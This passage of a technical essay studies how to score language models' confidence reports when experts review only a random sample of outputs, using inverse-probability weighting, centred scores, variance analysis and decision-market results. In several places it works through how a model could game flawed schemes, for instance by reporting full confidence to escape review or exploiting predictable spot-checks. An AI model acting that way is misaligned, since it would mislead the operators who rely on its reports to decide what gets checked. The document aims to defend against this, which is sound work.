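If reports of exactly 1 are never reviewed, the payments cannot make honest reporting the best choice for every model, even when all other reports have some chance of review. Suppose the operator sets π(r) = 1 − r and adjusts the payments so that each report below 1 earns on average what 2ry − r² would earn under full review. A report of 1 earns a fixed amount c. A model that is certain of its output can earn as close to 1 as it likes by reporting a value close enough to 1, so it reports 1 only if c is at least 1. But with c = 1, every model reports 1, whatever its belief, because no honest report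 earns more. Language models often report one of a few very high values, so this problem could easily arise in practice. The rule π(r) = 1 − 0.9r avoids it, because a report of 1 still has a 10% chance of review.

Low-confidence outputs do not need a chance of review. An operator could discard every output reported below 0.3 without review and pay nothing for it. A curve that is 0 up to 0.3 and (q − 0.3)² above that is convex and never falls, so a payment exists that keeps reports above 0.3 honest and still rewards correctness. Reports below 0.3 show only that confidence is low, but the operator would not have used those outputs anyway.

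A positive chance of review is necessary but not sufficient. Overstating confidence still raised the average score under this rule when the Brier penalty applied only on review, because the slope condition failed. At a report of 0.7, the review probability times the spread is 0.37 × 0.4, or about 0.15, but the curve of honest average scores has a slope of about 0.34 there. The spread has to grow as the chance of review shrinks, and the unadjusted Brier penalty does not increase it to compensate.

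### Schemes that avoid random choice

Several papers do get honest advice without random decisions, and each of them might seem to offer a way around random review.

In the second half of their article, Chen and colleagues have a single expert recommend one action instead of forecasting the result of every action, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. In the energy example, the company could offer the expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then wants whatever the company wants, so the company doesn't need to choose at random. Chen and colleagues call a payment that aligns the expert's interests with the decision maker's a recommendation rule. They show that one exists exactly when a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences over the possible distributions of outcomes, which is always true of someone who maximises expected value.

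In the review setting, the model would recommend release or review and receive a share of the resulting value to the operator. Suppose this value is 1 for a correct released output, −9 for a wrong one, and 0 for a reviewed output. Release is then worthwhile when q is above 0.9, the cutoff in the running example. With a one-tenth share, the model would receive 0.1 for each correct released output and lose 0.9 for each wrong one, an average of q − 0.9. It would therefore recommend release only when q is above 0.9, and its average reward from release would rise with q.

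The operator can pay this share only if it knows whether released outputs are correct. If it can pay only for outputs whose labels it sees, it is left with the flagging scheme above, which pays 0.9 − q on average for reviewed outputs. In both schemes, the expected payment for release minus the expected payment for review is q − 0.9, so the model makes the same choice for any given output. But the flagging scheme rewards the model for wrong outputs, while the share rewards it for correct ones.

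*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, extends the idea of a share to a setting where an expert recommends an action and predicts its result, and the decision maker follows the recommendation. The paper studies which payments make both the recommendation and the prediction honest. A scoring rule that rewards only accurate prediction fails because the expert prefers actions with predictable results. With the quadratic score, a bad action whose result is certain earns the expert 1, while the best action earns only 1/m if it has m equally likely results.

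Apart from some edge cases, a proper payment can provably depend on the result only through how good it is for the decision maker. Besides the recommendation itself, the payment can strictly encourage honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. Every such payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the next one's price equals what the expert thinks a share is worth, so the decision maker can infer that estimate from the number bought.

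The combined reward is a payment of this kind. Suppose a share pays 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. Reporting r is then equivalent to buying 2r shares for a total of r², with the last share priced at r. A model that believes the output is correct with probability q expects to gain from each share priced below q, so it buys until the price reaches q and reports r = q. Othman and Sandholm found the same formula in 2010 as a payment for an expert whose highest-rated action the decision maker always takes. Damani and colleagues used it to train reasoning models fifteen years later.

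Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the number of shares can never be negative, since an expert who sold shares short would gain from the project's failure. For confidence reports, this means the payment spread must never be negative, the same condition that Tan and colleagues derived for safe rewards.

However, the shares don't help with released outputs, because a share pays according to a label and release produces none. If the operator cancels the shares in released outputs, the scheme is Hanson's voided market again. If the operator redeems them at the reported confidence, every model maximizes its payoff by reporting 1. Shares could work where errors in released outputs come to light on their own, as when a program crashes in use, but then release provides some of the outcome information that the theorem assumes is missing.

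Hudson instead makes two or more predictors compete. Each forecasts the result of every action and earns its own proper score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others. These differences add up to zero, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards an easily predicted action, because its rivals' proper scores rise by the same amount. If all predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker can always take the best action, and in every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no predictor gains by departing alone) the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

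Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training took account of how a forecast affected the choice of action. Under ordinary scoring, average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply as the model learned to steer the choice, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept improving. But in this test the chosen action always had an outcome to score. If two models state their confidence in an output and the operator releases it without review, the operator cannot tell which model's confidence was more accurate.

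One of Hudson's variants comes nearer to solving the problem. Its decision rule always picks an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. For review, the equivalent would be to have two models rate each output and an expert check it whenever their reports differ. Suppose one model reports r and the other p, and on review the first earns its Brier score minus the other's. If the first model's belief is q, its expected payment is (p − q)² − (r − q)². Honest reporting is best and earns (p − q)², which is lowest at q = p. The only report that goes unreviewed is r = p, at the lowest point of this curve, which fits the flat-curve result.

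If both models report 1 for an output they believe has a 0.7 chance of being correct, either one can raise its average score by 0.09 by reporting 0.7 instead and triggering a review. If they share the same belief and both report it, they agree and no review is needed, so in theory the threat of review is enough to keep their reports honest.

Hudson notes that the proof relies heavily on the two models having the same information. Models with slightly different information would disagree a little about almost every output, so the experts would have to review nearly all of them. The operator could ignore differences smaller than, say, 0.05, but then the reports would be honest only to within about that margin. Two copies of one model would agree far more often, but they would also make the same mistakes, and the experts would not see the errors they shared.

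Training can also stall if both models start out reporting 1 for everything. They then never disagree, so every reward is zero and neither learns anything until one happens to report something else. Because the reward depends on how wrong the other model is, not on whether the output is correct, a model that both writes and rates the outputs would get the highest reward from outputs the other model misjudges. An operator who used this rule would still need random spot-checks of the outputs on which the models agree.

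## How to score an output that was drawn for review

At a report of 0.95, the slope condition requires a gap of 1.9 between the scores for correct and incorrect outputs under full review. If experts review only one such output in twenty, the gap must be 38. An operator gets this gap by dividing an ordinary proper score by the review probability. This keeps reports honest only if the operator divides by the true probability, and most of the procedure is there to ensure that.

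1. Publish the review probability π(r) for every report, and keep it above zero for every report that can lead to release.
2. Fix the output and its report, so that neither can change later.
3. Draw a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and send the output to an expert if the number is below π(r).
4. Log the output, the report, π(r) and the result of the draw at that moment.
5. Review every output that the draw selected, and use no other reviews for scoring.
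6. Pay every output, including the released ones, using the logged probability.

In the running example, suppose the operator reviews every output reported below 0.9 and 5% of those reported at 0.9 or above. Each day, the operator then reviews 2,000 doubtful outputs and spot-checks about 400 others.

### Dividing by the review probability

Chen and colleagues describe an overworked teaching assistant who grades one exam question at random. The assistant must divide the marks for that question by its chance of being picked. Suppose a student's answers to four questions deserve 10, 6, 8 and 2 marks, for a total of 26.

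| Question | Marks deserved | Chance of grading | Grade if the assistant picks it | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

The student's grade is never exactly 26, but it averages 26. One more mark on any question raises that average by one, so the student gains nothing by neglecting the fourth question. Without the division, a mark on the first question would be worth four times as much as a mark on the fourth.

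The same calculation works for outputs. The operator pays S(r, y)/π(r) if an expert reviews the output and 0 if the operator releases it. The average over the draw is

π(r) · S(r, y)/π(r) + (1 − π(r)) · 0 = S(r, y).

Inverse-probability weighting divides a reviewed output's score by its probability of review and gives unreviewed outputs 0. Each output's expected score is then the score it would get if it were certain to be reviewed. This holds whether the output is correct or wrong, so it needs no assumption about what the model believes. If a model believes its output is correct with probability q, its expected score for reporting r is therefore q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0), the same as if experts reviewed everything, and a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper. For example, under the combined reward, with a report of 0.95 and a 5% chance of review, an output released without review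 earns 0, a reviewed correct one earns 19.95 and a reviewed wrong one earns −18.05.

### The part of the reward that needs no label

Only one of the two terms in 2ry − r² contains the label. The operator knows r for every output, so it can charge r² on all of them and apply the weight to the other term alone:

−r² always, plus 2ry/π(r) on review.

The average score over the draw is again 2ry − r². For a report of 0.95, a released output and a reviewed wrong output now both score −0.90, while a reviewed correct output scores 37.10.

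*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a decision market that pays in this way. Traders pay up front for securities on the outcomes of every action and get no refund for the actions that the decision maker does not take. When the outcome of a security on the chosen action occurs, the security pays 1 divided by the probability with which that action was chosen.

This design fixes the share scheme that failed on released outputs. The operator keeps the r² that the model paid for its 2r shares even when it releases the output. If the output is among the 5% that are spot-checked and is found correct, the operator pays 20 per share instead of 1.

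Wang and Pfeiffer also show why two payments can differ in every case and still agree on average. The difference between them is a fair lottery, a ticket that costs I and returns I/π with probability π. Its average net value is zero, even when its price depends on the report. Adding a ticket priced at r² to the weighted score gives the payment above, with its fixed charge and rare large prize. If the operator instead buys the ticket from the model for r², the resulting payment has a more useful pattern.

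### The centred score

The centred score is

r² always, plus 2r(y − r)/π(r) on review.

Its average over the draw is r² + 2r(y − r) = 2ry − r², so it has the same expectation as the combined reward under full review. The fixed part, r², is an honest reporter's average reward. The operator thus gives each output its predicted reward and uses reviews only to correct the prediction. The table shows all three rewards for an honest report with r = 0.95 and π = 0.05.

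| Result | Chance | Weighted score | Charge and prize | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 95% | 0 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reviewed, correct | 4.75% | 19.95 | 37.10 | 2.80 |
| Reviewed, wrong | 0.25% | −18.05 | −0.90 | −35.20 |
| Average | | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |

In every column, a reviewed correct output scores 38 points more than a reviewed wrong one, as the slope condition requires. Under the centred score, an honest report also has the same expected score, 0.9025, whether or not an expert reviews the output.

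Giving a score of r² on release may look like the flawed repair in which the teacher gives students who are not retested the grade they claimed, but it makes a larger correction on review. Suppose an output has a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.95. It scores 0.90 in the 95% of cases where the operator releases it, above the honest average of 0.49. On review it scores −8.60 on average, which brings the overall average down to 0.43. The average loss from misreporting is 0.0625, or (0.95 − 0.7)², the same as under full review. Only the rare reviews deter misreporting, so the scores are noisy.

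The construction works for any proper scoring rule S. If G(r) is the average score of an honest report r, the operator gives every output a score of G(r) and adds (S(r, y) − G(r))/π(r) when the output is reviewed.

Statisticians call this form augmented inverse propensity weighting. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses it to estimate an average label from a small number of expert labels. A model predicts the label of every item, experts label a random sample that favours uncertain items, and each observed prediction error is weighted by 1/π, where π is the item's probability of being sampled. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) applies the same correction to tests of language models in which only some prompts have trusted labels. In a confidence score, the prediction comes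 from the model's own report, but raising the baseline r² does not itself improve the expected score. The score adds r² for every output and subtracts r²/π with probability π, so the two terms cancel on average.

### Review rates that depend on the report

Without weights, under the review rule π(r) = 1 − 0.9r, a model with belief 0.7 could cut its expected Brier penalty from 0.078 to 0.030 by reporting 1. Dividing each penalty by the probability of review removes this incentive. An honest report then has a 37% chance of review and an average penalty of 0.21/0.37 when reviewed, so its expected penalty is 0.21. A report of 1 has a 10% chance of review and an average penalty of 0.30/0.10 when reviewed, so its expected penalty is 0.30. Reporting 1 still makes review less likely, but the larger weight offsets this.

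The same holds for the operator's jump at 0.9. A model with belief 0.9 is always reviewed if it reports 0.89 and has a one in twenty chance of review if it reports 0.90, but its average payment differs by only 0.0001 between the two reports. Operators can therefore use the reports to send experts to the doubtful outputs and still get honest reports on the confident ones.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove this for forecasts in general. If every action keeps a positive probability, the weighted score is strictly proper even when the forecast changes those probabilities. They also show that random choice without the weights is not enough. In one example, a decision maker picks between two actions at random a third of the time and otherwise follows the forecasts. Under the unweighted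 Brier score, a forecaster scores better with false forecasts for both actions (−0.22) than with true ones (−0.24).

The review rate can also rise with the report. Zarkoob and colleagues note that in peer grading, an instructor who sees only very high grades for a piece of work may suspect dishonest reporting and want to check that work more often. The rate can differ between topics too.

The same correction would remove the distortion that Zhang and colleagues measured in importance ratings. If their verifier had given every factor a nonzero probability of being checked and divided each score by that probability, the noise would have lowered the model's expected score by the same amount whatever the model reported.

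### What breaks if the operator skips a step

The output and the report should both be final before the draw. Suppose a pipeline runs an extra automatic check on every drawn output before the expert sees it. If the check raises accuracy from 95% to 99%, the report that scores best is 0.99, even though 5% of the outputs that go into use are wrong. Letting the report change after the draw is worse, because the model can then lower it only for the outputs that experts will see.

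Drawing each review decision from fresh randomness keeps the model from predicting which outputs will be reviewed. Reviewing every twentieth confident output gives the right rate, but a model that can count can predict which outputs will go unreviewed. Under the centred score, it earns 1 on each of those by reporting 1, even if the output is nonsense. Training can produce the same behaviour without any counting. If release without review correlates with a feature the model can see, such as the time of day, its reports will drift upwards wherever that feature appears.

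Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a way to make random draws that engineers can replay later. Their system at Microsoft chose, among other things, which stories to show on the MSN homepage, and it picked some at random to learn what readers liked. For each decision, it seeded a new random number generator with the decision's key and an application ID. Readers of a news site gain nothing by predicting the draw, but in a review scheme, anything that can read the key could compute whether an output will be reviewed. The operator should therefore add a secret value that the model never sees.

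*Logging the probability.* Agarwal and colleagues insist on recording the probability at the moment of decision because they had seen it lost in several ways. MSN's editors sometimes overrode the system's choice by locking a story in place, and a typical log then recorded the editors' story with the probability of a different one. Other systems stored a pointer to a database entry that changed before anyone used it. The same mistake here would be to log a pointer to the model's current confidence in an output instead of the number the model reported.

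An operator without a log might estimate the review rate from the share of outputs that experts reviewed, but this fails in small batches. If a batch has 20 outputs reported at 0.9 or above, each with a 5% chance of review, then in 36% of such batches none of them is reviewed and no correction is applied. In the other batches, the estimated rate is on average too high for the corrections to make up for this. The average correction shrinks to 64% of its proper size. A model with belief 0.7 then scores 0.62 by reporting 1, compared with 0.49 for an honest report.

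Boeken and colleagues ran simulations with rates estimated from samples of 2 to 46 observations and found the same kind of bias, which shrank as the samples grew. An unbiased estimate would be enough to keep forecasts honest, but they do not know whether one exists.

The peer-grading system in *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) assigns spot-checks at random by default, but teaching assistants may also browse the assignments and choose others to check. Reviewers will want this freedom, and it is a good way to catch errors, but the extra labels must stay out of the scores. Suppose experts notice and review half of the wrong outputs that the draw missed, and the operator scores them all as if they had come from the draw. A wrong output reported at 0.95 now has a 52.5% chance of review, while the formula still divides by 0.05. The average centred score for an honest report of 0.95 falls from 0.90 to 0.05.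 Reporting 0.89 for the same outputs guarantees review and still averages 0.90, so the model does best by lowering its confident reports, which sends those outputs to the experts as well.

A backlog has the opposite effect. If experts finish only half of the spot-checks and the operator scores the rest as released, the true spot-check rate is 2.5%. A report of 1 then scores q on average, whatever the model's belief q, while an honest report below 0.9 averages only q². The model does best by reporting 1 for every output, so experts see almost none of them. Operators should therefore draw fewer outputs than their experts can handle and finish every review.

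Experts should not see the confidence report while they judge the output. Boeken and colleagues assume in their proof that the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. An expert who reads "0.95" may look less hard for errors, and a higher report would then make a favourable label more likely.

Training has to use every output, including the 95% that are not reviewed, for which the centred score is r². Training only on the reviewed outputs pushes reports down. Among reviewed outputs with belief 0.95, an honest report of 0.95 scores 0.90 on average, while a report of 0.90 scores 2.61 on average.

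Payments also have to wait for slow reviews. Experts may confirm a correct output faster than they can establish an error, in which case the first labels to arrive would be too favourable. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem in a news service, where quick clicks on sensational headlines could mislead a system that learned from responses as they arrived. Their service therefore holds every decision for a fixed period, ten minutes on MSN, before training on it, and then counts a missing click as no click. An operator can't treat an unfinished review the same way, because it is evidence of neither a correct output nor a wrong one.

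### What the model has to know about the rate

Because π(r) cancels, the model doesn't need an estimate of the review rate. It only has to rely on the rate never being zero and on the score using the true rate. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that most forecasters in a decision market cannot know the equivalent probabilities, because these depend on a final forecast that someone else will make.

A model that reasons about how its operator will treat it may expect only half of the promised spot-checks to happen. The calculation for the backlog then applies, and the model's best report is 1 even if every spot-check takes place. The operator can prevent this by stating the rule and by giving the model a record of past draws that shows the rule was followed.

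Training by reinforcement learning requires less, because the updates follow the rewards received. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested this in a simulation with several learning agents and two urns, each of a hidden type. The agents received private clues and took turns reporting how likely each urn was to be of the winning type. A decision rule then selected one urn to open, and the agents earned a proper score divided by the probability of selecting it.

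When the rule gave both urns a chance of being opened, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the group trained as efficiently as a single agent with all the clues. When the rule always opened the urn with the higher forecast, they learned to manipulate it, although the resulting choices were often surprisingly good. These agents were simple statistical learners with only two urns. A language model trained with the weighted score at a 5% rate would earn 0 on nineteen out of twenty confident outputs, which is a much harder signal to learn from.

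## The noise from rare reviews, and why capping it breaks honesty

A payment can be right on average and far off for any single output. At a 5% review rate, an honest report of 0.95 has a centred score of 0.90 nineteen times out of twenty and −35.20 about once in 400 outputs. The variance, the average squared distance of a payment from its mean, determines how many outputs are needed before the incentive is detectable above this noise. Operators are also tempted to cap large negative scores, but capping removes the incentive to report honestly.

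### The variance of each payment

Under the combined reward, 2ry − r², a correct output scores 2r more than a wrong one. If experts review everything, the reward's variance is v = 4r²q(1 − q), which is 0.17 for an honest report of 0.95.

With rare reviews, all three payments in the previous section have the same form. The operator gives every output a fixed amount a and adds (S − a)/π on review, where S is the score under full review. The average over the draw is S whatever a is. The variance is

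v/π + ((1 − π)/π)·(m − a)²,

where m is the output's average score under full review. The first term is noise from the label. The second is noise from the draw, and it disappears only if a equals m, so that review does not change the payment on average. The table applies the formula to an honest report of 0.95 with π = 0.05, where m is 0.90.

| Payment | Fixed amount a | Noise from the label | Noise from the draw | Variance |
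|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | none | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Centred score | 0.90 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Plain weighting | 0 | 3.4 | 15.5 | 18.9 |
| Charge and prize | −0.90 | 3.4 | 61.9 | 65.3 |

No payment with the same expected-score curve can have a variance below 3.4. The slope condition requires the payments for a reviewed correct output and a reviewed wrong one to differ by 2r/π, or 38. That difference alone contributes 0.05 × 38² × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 3.4, to the variance.

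The centred score loses some of its advantage when the report is dishonest. The average score m is then 2rq − r², while the fixed amount is still r², so the draw adds

((1 − π)/π)·4r²(r − q)².

For a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.95, this adds 4.3 to the variance of 15.2 that comes from the label. An honest report of 0.7 at the same review rate has a variance of 8.2.

The extra term appears whenever reports are too high, including when the model is simply overconfident, and the operator can shrink it with a better prediction. Suppose earlier spot-checks found that outputs reported at 0.95 were correct 80% of the time. The operator can then set a to 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.95², or about 0.62, instead of 0.90. Honest reporting stays optimal because the average payment doesn't depend on a. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) generalizes this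 to estimating an average. It shows that multiplying the prediction by any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and it gives a formula for the weight with the least variance. The operator should fix a before the draw, using only earlier reviews.

### Averages, fixed samples and strata

Averaging over n outputs divides the variance by n. If the model honestly reports 0.95 for all 8,000 outputs in the confident group, the day's average centred score has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.02, compared with 0.05 under plain weighting. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured how missing labels affect a centred estimate. With trusted labels for only 10% of its 5,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval widened from 4.4 to 11.8 percentage points.

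The operator can also select exactly 400 of the 8,000 outputs at random instead of drawing separately for each, and every output still has a 5% chance of review. With separate draws, the number of reviews varies around 400 with a standard deviation of about 19, which causes the second term in the variance formula. When all the outputs have the same report and belief, fixing the number removes this variation from the day's average, and plain weighting then does as well as the centred score.

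Stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number of outputs from each band of reports, extends the gain to mixed batches. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests this kind of audit on language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups the answers by stated confidence, samples them without replacement and runs 5,000 simulations for each of five review budgets.

A fixed number of reviews also avoids the bias from estimated review rates, because the share of outputs selected is the true review probability. All reports in the batch need to be final before the selection, or a model could learn that the day's reviews had run out. Every band also needs at least one review. If a band has 13 outputs, 5% is less than one, so the operator should review one and use a probability of 1/13.

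These methods make averages more stable but leave each reward as noisy as before. Reinforcement learning scales the update from each output by that output's reward, so training still benefits from the centred score even when the operator fixes the number of reviews.

### Who bears the largest payments

Chen and colleagues proved that if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero, the payer's worst-case loss in a strictly proper decision market is unbounded. The slope condition leads to the same problem for confidence reports. At a report of 0.95, the gap of 38 points grows to 1,900 if the review rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, and either the payer or the reporter has to bear it.

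The lowest review probability that a budget allows is the largest payment under full review divided by the budget. Under plain weighting, a report of 0.95 earns at most 0.9975 under full review, so an operator who can pay at most 20 for any one output must review at least about 5% of outputs with that report.

The choice of payment rule determines whether the operator or the reporter bears most of the risk. With the charge and prize, the reporter pays r² in advance and can lose at most 0.90 on this report, while the operator may have to pay a net 37.10. With the centred score, the operator pays at most 2.80 and the reporter can lose 35.20. Wang and Pfeiffer show that the creator of a securities market can't be certain that any deposit will cover the payout, because traders can buy any number of shares. A confidence report buys at most two shares, so at a 5% review rate the operator never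 owes more than 40 on one output.

An insurer can take over part of the risk. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, proposes one who sells the operator a fair lottery ticket that pays out on review. Suppose the operator uses the charge and prize and pays 1.9 to insure each output reported at 0.95. On review, the insurer pays 38, which covers the prize. The operator's cost is then at most 1.00 per output, and the reporter's is still at most 0.90.

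Wang and Pfeiffer expect that a real insurer would charge a fee. But if the operator reviews exactly 400 of 8,000 such outputs, the insurer collects 15,200 and pays out 15,200, so the operator does not need to charge one. This insurance covers only the risk from the random draw of outputs for review. A policy that compensated the reporter for wrong outputs would cancel the incentive to be honest.

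This matters most for human reporters, because proper scoring rules assume that people care only about their average payment. For example, suppose a contractor states confidence in their own work, and each report has a 5% chance of review. The contractor has savings of 50 points and values money logarithmically, so losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it pleases. If they believe their work is 95% likely to be correct, they do best by reporting about 0.87 under the centred score and about 0.64 under the charge and prize. Paying in chances of winning one fixed prize would remove this distortion in theory, because the value of a chance is proportional to its size.

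### Capping the payments

The usual response to extreme weighted rewards in machine learning is to clip them. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that rewards weighted by inverse probabilities can have high variance when the probabilities are small, and that clipping can address this. But clipping the rewards for confidence reports removes the penalty that keeps the reports honest.

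Suppose every report has a 5% chance of review and the operator uses the centred score but never lets a payment fall below −10. The table shows the average payments for an output with belief 0.8.

| Rule | Honest report of 0.8 | Report of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Floor at −10 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Without the floor, a model that reports 1 scores 1 on every released or correct output and −39 on a reviewed wrong one. The floor raises the −39 to −10 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Reporting 1 is then best for every belief below 1. Even when the output is certainly wrong, reporting 1 averages 0.45, because it scores 1 in the 95% of cases where nobody checks the output and −10 in the other 5%.

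A looser floor does less damage, but the damage is still large. A floor at −30 changes the payments only for reports above about 0.88, yet any model with a belief between 0.55 and 1 does better by reporting 1 than by reporting honestly. The floor is harmless only at −39 or below, where it never applies.

If the operator caps the weight by dividing by 0.1 whenever π is smaller than that, an output with a 5% chance of review gets only half its proper correction. As with the half-finished reviews, the model then does best by reporting 1.

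Under plain weighting, the same cap pushes reports down. An honest report of 0.95 gets an average score of only 0.45, while a report of 0.89, which guarantees review in the running example, averages 0.90. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) derives a comparable distortion in learning from logged decisions, where clipping the weights makes training aim for a policy that underweights actions the logging system rarely took.

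Small losses in the correction also distort reports. If the average correction shrinks to a fraction c of its proper size, with c above one half, the best report for a model with belief q is cq/(2c − 1), capped at 1. At c = 0.9, a model with belief 0.8 does best by reporting 0.9, which moves the output from certain review to release. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaBet* that even the ordinary logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper when a developer sets a minimum probability to avoid infinite penalties.

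Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move the model's probabilities, rather than to cap rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this clipping did not bias confidence, even with very tight limits.

### Normalised rewards and normalised weights

Training software can introduce the same problem even if nobody decides to cap rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

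Bereket and Leskovec trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithmic score, and every prediction had a label from a real experiment. The trained model's ECE was 0.29, compared with at most 0.04 without the division or with either of two other training methods. Accuracy was nearly the same in every case, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

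They also ran a simulation with 20 categories of question whose true rates they knew. GRPO learned to predict 1%, the lowest value available, for every category with a true rate below one half, and 99% for every category above it.

When reports cluster above one half, scores vary more when the event fails to happen than when it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the larger variations more, and these include the penalties for overconfidence. Ye and colleagues derived the target that training moves towards when the groups are large. It is each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. If the true probability of being correct is 0.8 and the standard deviation is three times as large for wrong outputs, the target is 0.92. Depending on how the scores vary, the distortion can also lower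 confidence. Ye and colleagues proved that subtracting the group mean does not change the target, and they trained their own forecasting model without the division.

Rare reviews make the division more harmful. Suppose a group has two answers, each with belief 0.8, and the model reports 0.8 for one and 1 for the other. Under the centred score with a 5% review rate, the honest report scores higher on average, 0.64 against 0.60. After the division, only the order of the two scores matters, because the higher always becomes the same positive number and the lower the same negative number. The answer reported at 1 scores higher in about 95% of groups. It scores lower only if experts review it and find it wrong, or review the other and find it correct. Training therefore pushes reports towards 1.

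Another common way to reduce noise is to self-normalise the weights, which means dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights that occurred instead of by the number of outputs. Suppose a training batch has nine doubtful outputs and one confident one. Experts always review the doubtful outputs, which each have a weight of 1, and review the confident one with a 5% chance, so it has a weight of 20. If they review the confident output, the weights add up to 29 instead of the expected 10. Its correction is then about a third of its proper size, so the model does best by reporting 1. In the operator's daily batch of 10,000, one more review changes the sum by 0.2%, and the distortion is negligible.

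### Learning from rare rewards

Wang and Pfeiffer's urn simulation checked outcomes much more often than a 5% spot-check rate would. Each urn contained either two-thirds or one-third red balls, and an agent's private clue was the colour of one ball. The decision rule opened the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10%, so no weight exceeded 10. Agents earned a logarithmic score for improving on the previous agent's forecast.

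In runs with 3 to 15 agents, training time did not grow with the number of agents, but a single agent that received all the clues needed more training as the number of clues increased.

When the rule always opened the urn with the higher forecast, the results depended on the agents' starting point. A single agent learned to report accurately in most runs, even though misreporting would have earned a higher score. In other runs, after seeing a red ball from one urn, it learned to understate the other urn's chances so that the principal opened the first urn. It never learned to do the same after seeing a blue ball. In that case, misreporting raises the agent's score only if it understates the other urn's chances by a lot, and smaller understatements lower its score without changing which urn is opened.

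With three agents, the first learned to overstate both urns and took most of the total score. The other two corrected its forecasts, so the final forecast was about as accurate as under the random rule.

Learners that improve by small steps can therefore miss an exploit that requires a large jump. But this gives little protection to an operator who reviews only doubtful outputs, because a learner can avoid review with a small step.

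Recent research has begun to train language models with few labels, but to improve their answers rather than their confidence reports. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with true answers for only 20% of questions. For some of the rest, they used the majority answer among the model's own attempts as the label. Models trained on majority answers alone improved at first, then collapsed as they reinforced their own mistakes. When a classifier chose which questions got true answers, by predicting where those answers would change training most, the models consistently did better than a method without any true answers and came much closer to the performance of full supervision.

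This scheme keeps the majority answers that the classifier rates most reliable and never checks them, so the classifier's confident mistakes go uncorrected, much like confident errors above the operator's cutoff. It does not use inverse-probability weights. *DE-Venus* (2026) also uses substitute rewards for unlabelled questions and weights them by their estimated reliability, not by the chance of observing a label.

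No large-scale test of audited confidence scores appears to exist. The experiments that trained language models with proper scores had a label for every output, and Zhang and colleagues' audits did not involve training. It is therefore an open question whether a large model can learn honest confidence when only 5% of its outputs are reviewed.

The variance formulas give a rough idea of how many outputs a developer would need to tell whether, at a belief of 0.95, an honest report scores better than a report of 1. The average difference is only 0.0025. If the two reports come from separate outputs, each with its own draw, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 4.7 million outputs of each kind, with 237,000 of each reviewed. The low review rate isn't the main reason so many labels are needed, because full review would still take about 231,000 of each kind.

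Sharing one label across several reports greatly reduces the number of outputs and reviews needed. The developer can have the model write one output, sample several confidence reports for it, and score them all with plain weighting against the same draw and the same label. Most of the noise is then common to all the reports and cancels when the developer compares them. The same comparison needs only about 6,200 outputs and 310 reviews, less than a day's spot-checks in the running example. Ye and colleagues train their forecasting model in a similar way, scoring a group of forecasts against one shared outcome. This method helps only with the reports, because the model still needs to compare different outputs to learn which are more often correct.

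The least noisy score may not give the least noisy training. *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies models that make several decisions with shared parameters, as a language model does when it writes an answer and then a report. In one example with two yes-or-no decisions, predicting each decision's value exactly leaves some variance in the update, while a further correction removes all of it. The correction needs no extra feedback and improved learning in all three of the paper's tasks, some of which used language models. The paper does not test it with confidence reports or random reviews.

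## Choosing how many confident outputs to review

A higher review floor makes the scores less noisy but requires more expert reviews. In the running example, experts already review the 2,000 outputs reported below 0.9. A floor of 2% on the other 8,000 adds 160 reviews a day, 5% adds 400, and 10% adds 800.

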